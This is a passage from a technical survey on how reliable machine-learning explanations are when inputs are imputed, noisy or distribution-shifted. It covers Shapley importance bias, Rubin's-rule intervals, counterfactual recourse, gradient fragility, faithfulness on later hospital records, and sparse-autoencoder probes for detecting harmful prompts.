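In the experiments above, the model and the inputs usually changed together. *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of the inputs by fixing the model and imputing only the data used to compute its explanations. It addresses the case where several hospitals pool their records but some never perform a particular test, so those hospitals' records lack that feature entirely.

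Global importance here measures how much each feature improves the model's predictions. Suppose the outcome is exactly 2 × urea. The model's squared error is then zero with urea and four times urea's variance without it, and the difference is urea's importance. If half of the test records contain the average in place of the real urea value, urea does not reduce the model's error on those records. The measured importance is therefore half the true importance, and adding more imputed records does not correct this.

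Li and colleagues tested this on air pollution in Beijing and on cognitive test scores of patients at American Alzheimer's centres. Each dataset had 300 complete records and thousands more from three sites. The researchers deleted two or three features from each site's records. The table gives the squared error of the importance values, summed over features, for a linear model and a basic neural network. The two datasets have different scales.

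| Records used | Air quality (× 1,000): linear, network | Cognitive scores: linear, network |
|---|---|---|
| The 300 complete records only | 42.7, 39.0 | 6.83, 7.07 |
| Those plus the other sites, with averages in the gaps | 12.1, 23.3 | 6.23, 21.53 |
| FUSHAP, the researchers' method | 5.8, 8.8 | 1.03, 1.79 |

For the network that predicted cognitive scores, adding more than 11,000 imputed records tripled the error. Almost all of that error was bias. The estimates that used imputed records varied little between repetitions, so they would have looked precise. On the air-quality data, adding imputed records reduced the error because the gain in precision outweighed the bias.

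FUSHAP avoids imputation. It estimates importance from the complete records and calculates how much each record affects that estimate. It then learns to predict this effect from the features that the other sites also record, and uses those sites' larger samples to correct the first estimate. This requires that, given certain recorded features, the remaining features and the outcome follow the same pattern at every site. A statistical test screens out sites that appear to violate this assumption. The method also needs enough complete records, because in simulations with only 100, the correction overfitted and made the estimate worse.

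The paper also concludes that a better standard imputation method would not remove the bias, because mean imputation and MICE gave nearly identical results. But its simulated features were independent of one another, so MICE had nothing from which to predict the missing values and could hardly do better than the mean. For the two real datasets, the paper reports only mean imputation, so it remains unknown whether good imputation would have corrected the network's explanations there.

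### Intervals that include the uncertainty of imputation

An importance score calculated from imputed data should come with a wider interval than one from complete data. Golchian and Wright (2025), in *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, tested whether it does. They studied three global explanations:

- **permutation importance:** the increase in prediction error when one shuffles a feature's values;
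- **partial dependence:** the average prediction at each value of a feature;
- **Shapley importance:** the average absolute Shapley value.

Each simulated dataset had 1,000 cases, generated from either a linear or a non-linear formula with correlated features. The study deleted 10%, 20% or 40% of the values under MCAR, MAR and MNAR. It filled the gaps either once, with averages or missForest, or several times, with two versions of MICE. The MICE versions produced 10, 20 or 40 completed datasets, depending on the missing rate. The study then resampled each completed dataset up to 20 times, fitted a linear model or XGBoost to every resample, and calculated the explanations and a 95% interval for each. It repeated the whole procedure 1,000 times and counted how often the interval contained the value expected from complete data.

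Single imputation mostly gave intervals that covered this value too rarely, and mean imputation did particularly badly for permutation and Shapley importance. This has three causes. First, every refitted model learns from the same filled-in numbers, so the differences between models do not reflect the uncertainty about them. Second, mean imputation makes the data look less variable than they are. Setting 40% of a feature's values to the average lowers its standard deviation by about 23%, and the intervals can end up narrower than those from complete data. Third, the importance estimates are biased, so an interval may be centred on the wrong value. Mean imputation understated importance, while missForest overstated it, perhaps because the imputation used the outcome and overfitted to the important features.

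Multiple imputation addresses the missing doubt with Rubin's rules, named after the statistician Donald Rubin. One computes the explanation on each of $M$ completed datasets, which gives estimates $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_M$, and averages them to $\bar\phi$. The total variance is

$$T=\bar U+\Bigl(1+\frac{1}{M}\Bigr)B,\qquad B=\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\phi_m-\bar\phi)^2$$

Here $\bar U$ is the average variance within a completed dataset, which would remain even if every filled-in value were correct. $B$ is the variance between the datasets, which comes from the imputation. The factor $1+1/M$ allows for the small number of imputations.

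Suppose a feature's attributions in five completed datasets are 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, each with a variance of 0.01. The average is 1.0. The squared deviations add up to 0.10, so the variance between datasets, $B$, is 0.10/4 = 0.025, and the total variance is 0.01 + 1.2 × 0.025 = 0.04. The standard error is the square root of this, 0.20. Someone who ignored the imputation would report a standard error of √0.01 = 0.10 and an interval half as wide.

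The same idea applies to one patient. If the plausible values for the missing urea have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, the attributions have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 4. Reporting 0 with a range of about −8 to 8 covers the true attribution of 6. If only the 0 were reported, a reader could conclude that urea did not matter. Here the model is fixed, so all the variation comes from the imputation.

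In Golchian and Wright's simulations, multiple imputation was in most cases the only approach with coverage close to 95%. This was partly luck, because MICE overestimated the variance while resampling underestimated it, and the two errors tended to cancel. The intervals also had to be corrected for the overlap between resamples. Without this correction, coverage was generally poor, as earlier work had found even for complete data. MICE worked best with the linear formula when it copied values from similar cases, and with the non-linear formula when it used random forests.

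Prediction error may be a poor guide to how much imputation changes an explanation, as an example with real data shows. Golchian and Wright used XGBoost to predict quality ratings for 1,599 Portuguese red wines and deleted 40% of the values completely at random. The mean squared error was 0.41 with complete data, 0.42 with MICE and 0.48 with mean imputation. Alcohol content was the most important feature in every version, but mean imputation greatly understated its importance and gave narrower intervals around it than the complete data did. Mean imputation makes some very strong and very weak wines look average, which removes the cases that show the effect of alcohol most clearly. Partial dependence showed the same pattern, with the largest deviations at very low and very high alcohol content.

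The order of the wine features stayed broadly the same, but when features are highly correlated, the order may change too. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes a test with ten synthetic features in two groups of five, with a correlation of 0.9 within each group. Across 30 models, 12 of the 20 pairs within groups had an unstable order even with no values missing. With 10% of the values missing completely at random, all 20 did. According to the paper, missing data leave less information for choosing between models that rely on different features in a group. A reader could trust such a ranking to show that a group matters, but not to show which of its features matter more.

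### Why a valid counterfactual can give failing advice

People often use a counterfactual explanation as advice. If a bank would have approved an applicant with one fewer existing loan, the applicant can pay one off. *Algorithmic Recourse with Missing Values* (Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues, 2023) describes how this can fail. An applicant earns $30,000 but leaves the income field blank, and the bank fills in the average, $66,000. For the filled-in record, the smallest change that would get the application approved is having one fewer existing loan. But the model would still reject someone with an income of $30,000 who made that change. If the bank uses the filled-in record and approves the loan, the applicant may be unable to repay it.

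Imputation can also change the decision. If the filled-in record already qualifies for the loan, the best advice is to change nothing, which is useless to an applicant whose real record does not qualify. For a linear classifier with one mean-imputed feature, Kanamori and colleagues derive an upper bound on the average difference between the advice for the imputed record and the best advice for the real one. The bound grows with the feature's variance, its weight in the model, and the chance that imputation changes the decision.

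Leofante, Neider and Yalçıner (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs*, distinguish the validity of a counterfactual from the validity of its recourse, which is the recommended change. A counterfactual is valid if the model gives it the desired output. The recourse is valid if applying that change to the real input produces the desired output. In their example, a classifier outputs yes when two numbers add up to at least 4. The real input is (1, 1), but the first number is missing and imputation fills it in as 2. The counterfactual (2, 2) is valid because it adds up to 4. The recourse is to add 1 to the second number, which changes the imputed input (2, 1) to (2, 2). The same change to the real input gives (1, 2), which adds up to only 3, so the recourse is invalid.

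The advice fails because it is stated as a change. "Reach 2 on both" would have worked, but the person would have to find out the missing number to follow it.

Leofante and colleagues tested ten counterfactual methods on two-layer neural networks trained on data about wine, diabetes, concrete and a power plant. Five of the methods were robust, meaning they were designed to produce counterfactuals that stay valid when the model is retrained or otherwise changed. The researchers removed one, two or three values per input completely at random and filled them in with averages, MICE or the values of similar cases. Nine of the ten methods always produced valid counterfactuals, but the recourse often failed.

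| Median recourse validity | One value missing | Three values missing |
|---|---|---|
| Robust methods | 0.856 | 0.703 |
| Other methods | 0.713 | 0.589 |

The researchers report that both differences are statistically significant, but the tests probably overstate the certainty because the settings share datasets and networks and so are not independent. Robust methods may do better because they place the counterfactual further beyond the decision boundary. This leaves room for an error in the imputed value, but it also requires the person to change more. Even so, robust methods failed in about three of ten cases when three values were missing.

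### Advice that works for several imputations

ARMIN, the method of Kanamori and colleagues, looks for advice that works for many plausible versions of the record. It draws $N$ imputed versions $\hat x_1,\dots,\hat x_N$ and finds the cheapest change $a$ that gives the desired answer for at least a share $\rho$ of them:

$$\min_a\; c(a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\bigl[h(\hat x_n+a)=+1\bigr]\ge\rho$$

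Here $c$ is the cost of the change, $h$ is the classifier, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the change works. The experiments used 100 imputations and a share of 0.75.

In the example with two numbers, if the second number is 1 and four imputations of the missing number are 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5, the additions needed are 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5. Imputing only the average, 1.75, would lead to a recommendation to add 1.25. ARMIN with a share of 0.75 recommends adding 1.5, which works for three of the four imputations. This still fails if the missing number is really 1, and only a share of 1 would produce the necessary advice to add 2. The share determines how much extra effort everyone makes so that the advice also works for people whose real values are least favourable.

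Kanamori and colleagues tested ARMIN on five datasets with logistic regression, random forests and a small network with 30 neurons. Its advice worked for the complete record more often than advice based on a single imputation, and required less effort than advice from a robust method that tried to satisfy all the imputations. In one credit example, the best advice for the complete record was to have three fewer seriously late payments, with an effort score of 3.00. When income was missing and filled in with the mean, the ordinary method recommended using less of the available credit, with a score of 2.75. This advice could not work for the complete record, because 3.00 was the lowest score of any change that would. The robust method's advice worked but scored 5.42, while ARMIN gave the same advice as for the complete record.

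Leofante and colleagues adapted ARMIN to continuous data, and their results allow a comparison with other methods. The table shows the results when two missing values are filled in with MICE. Cost is the distance between the real input and the counterfactual.

| Method | Concrete: recourse validity | Concrete: cost | Power plant: recourse validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCE, the smallest change that crosses the boundary | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
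| MCER, robust to small changes in the network's weights | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| STCE, robust to retraining | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| ARMIN | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.75 |

The smallest change worked about half of the time, as expected. It ends just across the boundary, so an imputation error in the wrong direction is enough to undo it, and errors in the two directions are about equally common. ARMIN did best on the power plant data and offered a good compromise on concrete. However, its counterfactuals were the least plausible of any method, meaning they lay furthest from the real data. The network's output is least reliable on such inputs, so a change that works on the model may not have the predicted effect in an actual power plant.

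The imputation method mattered as much as the counterfactual method. For PROPLACE, a robust method that also aims for plausibility, recourse validity on the power plant data was 0.66 when similar cases supplied the missing values, 0.54 with MICE and 0.31 with averages. ARMIN also depends on its imputations in this way. It is slower than the alternatives, and the share of imputations needed for the advice to work differs from person to person, so no single setting suits everyone.

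### Larger networks and values missing not at random

Few comparable tests exist for larger networks. The main studies cover linear models, trees and small networks on tables with at most a few dozen features, except for the digit images that Vo and colleagues classified with XGBoost.

| Study | Models explained | How values went missing |
|---|---|---|
| Vo and colleagues | Linear regression, XGBoost | MCAR |
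| Golchian and Wright | Linear regression, XGBoost | MCAR, MAR, MNAR |
| Li and colleagues | Linear models, trees, a basic network | Whole features absent at some sites |
| Kanamori and colleagues | Logistic regression, random forest, a network with 30 neurons | MCAR; MAR and MNAR on one dataset |
| Leofante and colleagues | Networks with two layers | MCAR |

Filled-in values affect explanations through the inputs in the same way for any model, because an explanation can only describe the values the model received. The size of the effect is harder to predict. A large network can respond to an imputed value through many interactions with other features, so its attributions could shift in ways that a linear model's cannot. In the results for cognitive scores, imputation did much more harm to the network's importance values than to the linear model's. This is a reason for caution, but the results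 come from one dataset.

There is also little evidence on MNAR gaps. In Golchian and Wright's simulations, the results were mostly similar under all three mechanisms, though under MNAR coverage could be lower, and every imputation method did considerably worse on the partial dependence of linear models. Kanamori and colleagues' only MNAR test used logistic regression on the credit data, with incomes removed from people who earned more than the median. ARMIN kept its advantage in that test, but the test did not include people who hide a low income, like the applicant in the loan example.

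Multiple imputation cannot be expected to solve this by itself, because it draws the missing values from a distribution estimated from the recorded ones. Suppose the laboratory's analyser returns no result when urea is above 10. Every patient with such a gap then has a true attribution of more than 2 × (10 − 5) = 10 points. Draws with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 still give an interval from about −8 to 8, which contains none of the possible true values. A researcher who suspects such a mechanism can repeat the imputation with higher values in the gaps and see whether the explanation changes. How much higher the values should be cannot be estimated from the data, so the researcher needs advice from someone who knows how the analyser works.

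## Do explanations stay faithful on noisy or shifted inputs?

Explanations can lose much of their faithfulness on shifted data even when the model stays accurate, and common tests can hide the loss. Noise and distribution shift leave no record of which input values they changed, unlike imputation, which leaves a mask showing which values were guessed.

A changed explanation is not necessarily a wrong one. Suppose a mammography model responds to the mass in the breast on images from its original scanner. The hospital then buys a scanner that prints a bright label in one corner of each image. There are three possible outcomes:

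- **The model now responds to the label, and the attribution moves to the corner.** The model has failed, but the explanation is faithful and exposes the failure.
- **The model still responds to the mass, but the attribution scatters across the image.** The explanation has failed.
- **The model now responds to the label, but the attribution still marks the mass.** The explanation has failed, and a radiologist has no reason to suspect it.

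Many studies measure stability, which is how similar the explanations are before and after a change to the input. Stability is low both when a map correctly shows that the model has switched to using the corner of the image and when the map scatters at random. A map that always marks the centre is perfectly stable, whatever the model does. Distinguishing these cases requires testing the model as well, for instance by covering the mass and the label in turn, although this has the same limits as other removal tests.

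### Why gradients can jump between nearby inputs

A network of rectified linear units divides its input space into regions. Its slopes are constant within each region but can jump at the border, although its output is continuous. Suppose a model's risk score is three times the larger of two rescaled laboratory values, and a patient's values are 1.01 and 1.00. Measurement noise could easily change them to 1.00 and 1.01. The score would still be 3.03, but an explanation based on slopes would attribute it entirely to the second value instead of the first.

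| Method | Values 1.01 and 1.00 | Values 1.00 and 1.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3, 0 | 0, 3 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 3.03, 0 | 0, 3.03 |
| Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) | 1.53, 1.50 | 1.50, 1.53 |

The gradient is right both times, because a small increase in the smaller value would not affect the score. The Shapley values hardly change because they combine the model's outputs for a few fixed sets of features, and those outputs change slowly. A doctor who saw only one gradient, with no error bar, would not know that repeating the blood test could reverse it.

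Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, showed how far such jumps can go in image networks. They call an explanation fragile if a second image exists that looks the same to a person and gets the same predicted class, but has a very different explanation. To find such images, they searched for the small change $\delta$ that alters the explanation $I$ the most:

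$$\max_\delta\; D\bigl(I(x),\,I(x+\delta)\bigr)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon\;\text{ and the same predicted class}$$

Here $D$ measures the difference between two explanations, and $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed to any pixel. One version of the search lowered the scores of the most important pixels, another moved the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and a third increased the importance of a region chosen in advance. The researchers attacked plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input. They used images from CIFAR-10 and 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs. All three methods could give very different maps for an image and its altered copy, even though both had the same label. Ghorbani and colleagues attribute this to the many bends in a deep network's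 decision boundary, because the gradient changes direction sharply near each bend.

The main objection is that an unstable explanation may faithfully describe an unstable model. The search held only the predicted class constant, so the probability could have dropped, for example from 0.95 to 0.55. Even if the output did not change, the network's slopes may differ between the two images, as they do in the laboratory example. The experiment therefore shows that the explanations are unstable, but not whether the explanation or the network is responsible. Either way, the instability is a practical problem because, as Ghorbani and colleagues point out, a doctor might use such a map to choose a biopsy site.

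The attacks also searched for the worst possible change, so their success is weak evidence of how often ordinary noise, such as random sensor error, would change an explanation. As a baseline, the researchers randomly raised or lowered every pixel by the same amount, which is closer to real noise.

### A shift that cannot have changed the model's reasoning

To blame the explanation with certainty, one needs a change that leaves the model's computation intact. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, constructed one. They added the same constant $m$ to every input and adjusted the biases in the network's first layer to cancel it:

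$$w^\top(x+m)+\bigl(b-w^\top m\bigr)=w^\top x+b$$

For example, take a unit with a weight of 2 and a bias of 0.1, and a pixel of 0.8. The unit computes 1.6 + 0.1 = 1.7. Subtracting 1 from every pixel turns 0.8 into −0.2, but raising the bias to 2.1 offsets this shift, so the unit still computes −0.4 + 2.1 = 1.7. Every later layer receives the same numbers as before, and the gradients are identical too.

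The researchers did this with a three-layer network for handwritten digits. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1 in one version and from −1 to 0 in the other. Both versions were 98.3% accurate.

| Method | Same explanation in both versions? |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient, guided backpropagation | Yes |
| Gradient multiplied by the input | No |
| Integrated gradients from an all-zero image | No |
| Integrated gradients from the darkest pixel value in the data | Yes |

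In the example, multiplying the gradient by the input gives the pixel a score of 1.6 in one version and −0.4 in the other. Zero meant black in the original images but white in the shifted ones, so the same all-zero baseline compared the digit with a black image in the first case and a white image in the second. The earlier example of a man's gender under two codings has the same cause. SmoothGrad, which averages explanations over noisy copies of an image, passed or failed along with the method it averaged.

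A baseline that adapts to the data solves only part of the problem. When Kindermans and colleagues added a chequered pattern to the inputs instead of a uniform constant, the pattern appeared in the integrated gradients for a digit with every baseline they tried. They conclude that normalising the data helps some methods with some transformations but does not guarantee reliable attributions.

Kindermans and colleagues base their test on the principle that an explanation should mirror the model's sensitivity to a transformation. The explanation should change when the model's response changes and stay the same otherwise. This principle also supports the objection to the fragility experiments.

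### Faithfulness on later hospital records

Real shifts change the data without anyone adjusting the network to compensate. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, tested explanations under one such shift. They trained a transformer to predict in-hospital deaths from the first 48 hours of intensive-care records in the MIMIC-III database. They then applied it without retraining to later admissions in MIMIC-IV, using only patients from 2014 onwards so that the two groups did not overlap.

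Their faithfulness measure is comprehensiveness, averaged over different numbers of removed measurements. To avoid unrealistic records, they replaced each removed value with the same patient's value for that variable at the nearest other time. They also measured plausibility by checking whether the highest-scoring measurements were ones that SOFA, an established organ failure score, would count as severe. Chance level for the plausibility measure is 0.5.

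| Method | Faithfulness: old data, new data | Agreement with SOFA: old data, new data |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.100, 0.097 | 0.616, 0.631 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.086, 0.045 | 0.567, 0.552 |
| Two-step rescaling of gradients | 0.088, 0.046 | 0.593, 0.587 |
| The researchers' own method | 0.149, 0.130 | 0.756, 0.756 |

The model ranked patients about equally well on both datasets, with an area under the curve of 0.861 on the old data and 0.864 on the new, but the faithfulness of the two gradient methods fell by almost half. A hospital that monitored only accuracy would have missed this drop. Asking doctors whether the explanations looked sensible would not have revealed it either, because agreement with SOFA barely changed.

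The network may instead have become less sensitive to any replacement on the new records. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the score for attention weights would then have fallen too. But the comparison covers only one network and one task, and its published results do not include random scores for the new data.

### Why a higher score can be misleading

Comparison with random scores matters because the faithfulness measure itself can shift with the data. In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) expected explanations to become less faithful on unfamiliar text but often measured the opposite. They fine-tuned BERT, a mid-sized language model, to classify the sentiment of reviews from six datasets, including reviews of films, Yelp reviews and Amazon reviews of musical instruments. They tested each model on its own domain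 and on two others, without further training.

For each text, they masked the 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words that each of five attribution methods ranked highest, and averaged the resulting comprehensiveness scores. They also repeated this with random word scores. The table averages the published scores over the six tests within a domain and the 12 outside it. Higher scores are better.

| Method | Own domain | Other domains | Lead over random: own, other |
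|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.18 | 0.22 | – |
| Attention multiplied by its gradient | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.21, 0.23 |
| Attention | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.05, 0.06 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.05, 0.04 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.02, 0.01 |

All the scores rose outside the training domain, including those for random masking. When the model trained on Yelp was tested on short sentences from film reviews, DeepLIFT's score rose from 0.16 to 0.21. The score for random masking rose by the same amount, from 0.12 to 0.17, so DeepLIFT's whole improvement came from the model's greater sensitivity to losing any words. In some tests, random masking scored higher than real methods. When the model trained on instrument reviews was tested on groceries, random masking scored 0.27, DeepLIFT 0.25 and attention 0.22.

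The formula may be part of the cause. The researchers divided each drop in probability by the drop from blanking the whole text. If blanking the text lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.50, a drop of 0.10 from masking a few words counts as 0.25. If an unfamiliar text starts at only 0.70 and also falls to 0.50 when blanked, the same 0.10 drop counts as 0.50. Lower confidence could therefore raise the score of every explanation, regardless of its quality.

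Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend using an attribution method outside the training domain only if it scores above the random baseline, and they treat a larger lead as a sign of greater faithfulness. Only attention multiplied by its gradient had a large lead, and it kept that lead in other domains. Raw scores generally improved outside the training domain, but scores relative to the random baseline did not generally improve, nor did they generally decline as the researchers had expected.

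They also tested models that first select part of the text and then classify the text using only the selected words. These were about as accurate on unfamiliar domains as models that read the full text. The selected words faithfully show what the classifying part received, because it had no access to the rest. They do not explain why the selecting part chose them, and that choice could pass on information about the rest of the text.

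### Attribution from an estimate of the loss

Some researchers have tried to design attribution methods for shifted data from the start. Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate and Robust Feature Importance Estimation under Distribution Shifts*, train a second network to predict how wrong the main network will be. Their method, PRoFILE, works as follows:

1. During training, feed the main network's internal activations into a small loss estimator. It learns to predict the main network's loss on each example.
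2. For a new input, record the estimated loss. No label is needed.
3. Mask one feature and estimate the loss again.
4. Score the feature by the increase.

If the estimated loss is 0.2 for a full record, 0.9 without the lactate and 0.3 without the blood pressure, lactate scores 0.7 and blood pressure 0.1. Scoring each feature takes one extra run.

Only the order of the losses matters for ranking features, so one version of the method trains the estimator on pairs of examples and penalises it only when it puts their losses in the wrong order. If the true losses are 0.2 and 1.5, for example, estimates of 3 and 5 incur no penalty. A second version uses Monte Carlo dropout to find a plausible range for each loss and penalises estimates outside it.

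The method depends on the estimator recognising unfamiliar inputs, although it learns only from the original data. The researchers trained the estimator on clean CIFAR-10 photographs and tested it on five kinds of corruption. The average estimated loss rose steadily as each corruption became more severe. This is encouraging, but an average over 500 images doesn't show whether the features within a single image are ranked correctly.

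To test the explanations, Thiagarajan and colleagues masked the highest-scoring features and measured the drop in the log-odds of the prediction, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. For example, a drop in probability from 0.90 to 0.50 lowers the log-odds by 2.2. On corrupted photographs, PRoFILE produced larger drops than the other methods tested for every corruption except glass blur, where the results were similar. It also did better than LIME, SHAP and a related method called CXPlain on synthetic tables whose correlations or variances had changed. None of these comparisons included random scores, so part of each drop may come from masking itself rather than the choice of features.

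Explaining an error also differs from explaining an output. Suppose a network calls a dog a cat because of frost on the lens. Masking the frosty patch would correct the answer and lower the loss, so an accurate loss estimator would give the patch a negative score and rank it near the bottom. But the network's output depended heavily on that patch, so a faithful attribution would rank it near the top. Loss and output give similar rankings when the model is right, but models make more errors on shifted data. PRoFILE also has to be trained together with the main network and changes its parameters, so a hospital could not simply add it to a model it had already bought.

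### Detecting a shift from the attributions

Since attributions depend on the inputs, a change in the distribution of attributions can reveal a shift before any outcomes are known. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) defines explanation shift as a difference between how a model's predictions are explained on the training data and on new data. One way to test for such a difference is to train a classifier to tell the two sets of attributions apart, which the thesis does to compare social groups. An area under the curve near 0.5 means the classifier has found no difference.

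Monitoring attributions can be more informative than monitoring outputs. Suppose a linear model adds 2 points of risk per unit of lactate and 1 per unit of urea, both rescaled. On a new ward, the average lactate is 1 unit higher and the average urea is 2 units lower. The average predicted risk is unchanged, but lactate's average attribution rises by 2 points and urea's falls by 2.

Monitoring explanations can also prevent false alarms that monitoring the inputs would raise. If patients on the new ward are taller and the model does not use height, the height attributions stay at zero, provided the method does not use conditional draws. Mougan Navarro reports that explanation shift was a more sensitive indicator of changed model behaviour than methods based on the data's distribution.

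The same property can hide a dangerous change. Suppose a hospital starts recording vaccinations in a column that an older model does not use. Vaccination lowers the patients' real risk, but the column's attribution is zero before and after, so the detector finds nothing. An input monitor would at least register the new entries. If no column records vaccination, both monitors miss the change, as would any method based only on inputs. An alarm also does not show that accuracy has fallen, since a model may work just as well on patients with higher lactate.

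For images, attributions may change too little to reveal a shift in the data. Chrysostomou and Aletras cite a study by Adebayo and colleagues (2020) in which attributions on out-of-distribution images resembled those on ordinary ones, so they could not be used to tell the two apart. This is to be expected if attributions highlight the outline of whatever object is in the image. If attributions stay the same after the model has begun to rely on something else, no statistical test on them can detect the change.

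### Reading a model's internal activations

The methods so far explain a prediction by its inputs. Another approach examines activations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers. A probe is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, trained to predict a property from these activations. For example, a probe might use a language model's activations to predict whether a prompt asks for something harmful.

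A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to find such properties without labels. It turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list $z$ and reconstructs the original from it. In its basic form,

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x+b_1),\qquad \hat x=W_2z+b_2$$

Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises nonzero entries in $z$, so most of these entries, called latents, are zero. One autoencoder in the experiments below has about 131,000 latents, of which roughly 114 are active at a time. Researchers label a latent by looking for what the texts that activate it most have in common, often using another language model.

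Both tools show what information the activations contain, which is weaker than faithfulness as defined here. A property can be easy to read from a layer even if the output does not depend on it.

### Sparse autoencoders compared with simple probes

If latents matched a model's real concepts, a classifier built on a few of them should cope well with noisy labels and shifted data, because it would have fewer accidental patterns to learn. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, using activations from the language model Gemma-2-9B. For each task, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the latents (usually 16 or 128) whose average activation differed most between the two classes. They compared these SAE probes with five ordinary methods applied directly to the activations.

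With plenty of clean data, adding sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes to the set of available methods slightly lowered the average score on test data. When up to half of the training labels were flipped, the SAE probe gave no meaningful average improvement over logistic regression at any noise level. Logistic regression generally did better than the SAE probe on eight tasks with covariate shift, where the test prompts were in another language, contained altered names or otherwise differed from the training prompts.

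In one of the eight tasks, the probe had to detect the phrase "living room". One latent, labeled as responding to mentions of living rooms, detected it almost perfectly in English, with an area under the curve of 0.99, but scored 0.64 on French prompts. The researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the latent responded most to English and not at all to French. The latent may correctly reflect how the network handles the English words, but its label is too broad. A user who relied on the label would conclude that a French prompt does not mention a living room, even when it does.

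Removing latents that seemed irrelevant to the task raised scores on shifted data by only 0.024 for this task and 0.052 for another, far less than the shift had lowered them. The useful latents therefore did not generalize to the shifted data, and accidental patterns were not the main problem.

A more favourable result came from a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A vote by three language models differed from 25% of the labels in a sample. On these disputed sentences, a single latent matched the vote more often than logistic regression did, although both had learned from the original labels. The two methods had about the same accuracy over all sentences, so the latent must have done worse on the undisputed ones.

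In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a comparison on one practical task, detecting harmful intent in prompts to a chat version of Gemma 2. They trained on 4,046 prompts. The 3,850 shifted test prompts came from other datasets and included new jailbreaks (wordings meant to get around a model's safeguards). Some prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters.

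An ordinary linear probe had an area under the curve of 1.0 on familiar prompts and above 0.999 on shifted ones. A probe using the best single autoencoder latent could not fit the training data. Probes with about 20 latents fitted it and did well on similar prompts, but were distinctly worse on shifted ones. Further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

The researchers also trained linear probes on the reconstruction $\hat x$ instead of the original activations to test whether the autoencoder discards useful information.

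| Autoencoder | Loss on similar test prompts | Loss on shifted prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Further trained on chat data | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The figures are the drop in performance compared with a probe on the original activations. Almost nothing seems to be missing on familiar prompts, but the drop is more than 15 times larger under shift. A test on data like the training data would not have revealed this larger drop.

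The linear probe benefited from data cleaning that relied on latents. Smith and colleagues had used latents to discover that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, and they removed such differences before the comparison. Otherwise, the probe might have learned to detect question marks. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in their own datasets with both latents and ordinary probes, so an autoencoder may be convenient for finding them but not necessary. Smith and colleagues also came to doubt that even a perfect autoencoder would do better under shift, because "harmful intent" may not be a combination of a few simple concepts.

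### Later results on sparse autoencoders

Better comparisons have weakened the case for SAE probes. An early blog post by Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels presented them as promising, but a later update called the results "substantially more negative". In the full study, combining latents from every word of a prompt raised the share of datasets on which SAE probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when ordinary probes could also use every word. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* still describes more ambitious work on SAEs as reasonable, but distinguishes this from believing that current SAEs work well. Smith and colleagues made basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

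These studies measure how useful autoencoders are, because nobody knows a language model's true concepts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. A language model's features may be easier or harder to recover than artificial ones, but the result makes it risky to assume that a list of latents includes everything a network represents.

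The intensive-care study had more positive results. The researchers' own method, a sparse autoencoder whose latents each cover a few clinical variables and limited periods of time, lost only 13% of its faithfulness on the later records. However, a second component, which selects the latents that matter for each prediction, was trained partly to choose ones whose removal changes the prediction. The faithfulness measure rewards much the same thing, so the method had an advantage over integrated gradients. Its performance also depended on the network. Averaged over both databases and all tasks, it was the highest-scoring method on four of the five networks that Yeo and colleagues tested, but on the fifth it scored only 0.016, compared with 0.067 for integrated gradients. They attribute the low score to that network's design, which mixes information from different variables and so prevents the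 autoencoder from tracing a latent back to particular measurements.

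## Can an explanation state its own uncertainty, and can uncertainty be explained?

Researchers have put error bars on attributions and built methods that explain why a model is uncertain. The error bars usually measure only one of several sources of uncertainty, and the published tests give little reason to expect them to widen on shifted or incomplete inputs. Explanations of uncertainty describe the model's own estimate, so they are of little use when the model is confidently wrong.

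### Sources of doubt in an attribution

The attribution for one patient can vary for at least three reasons:

- **Sampling:** LIME and SHAP usually run the model on a random selection of altered copies, so a second run for the same patient gives somewhat different scores.
- **Reference data:** the score for a lactate value depends on which other patients supply the substitute values.
- **Choice of model:** many networks can fit the same training data equally well and still behave differently elsewhere, as Thuy and Benoit (2024) note in *Explainability through uncertainty*. Their attributions can differ too.

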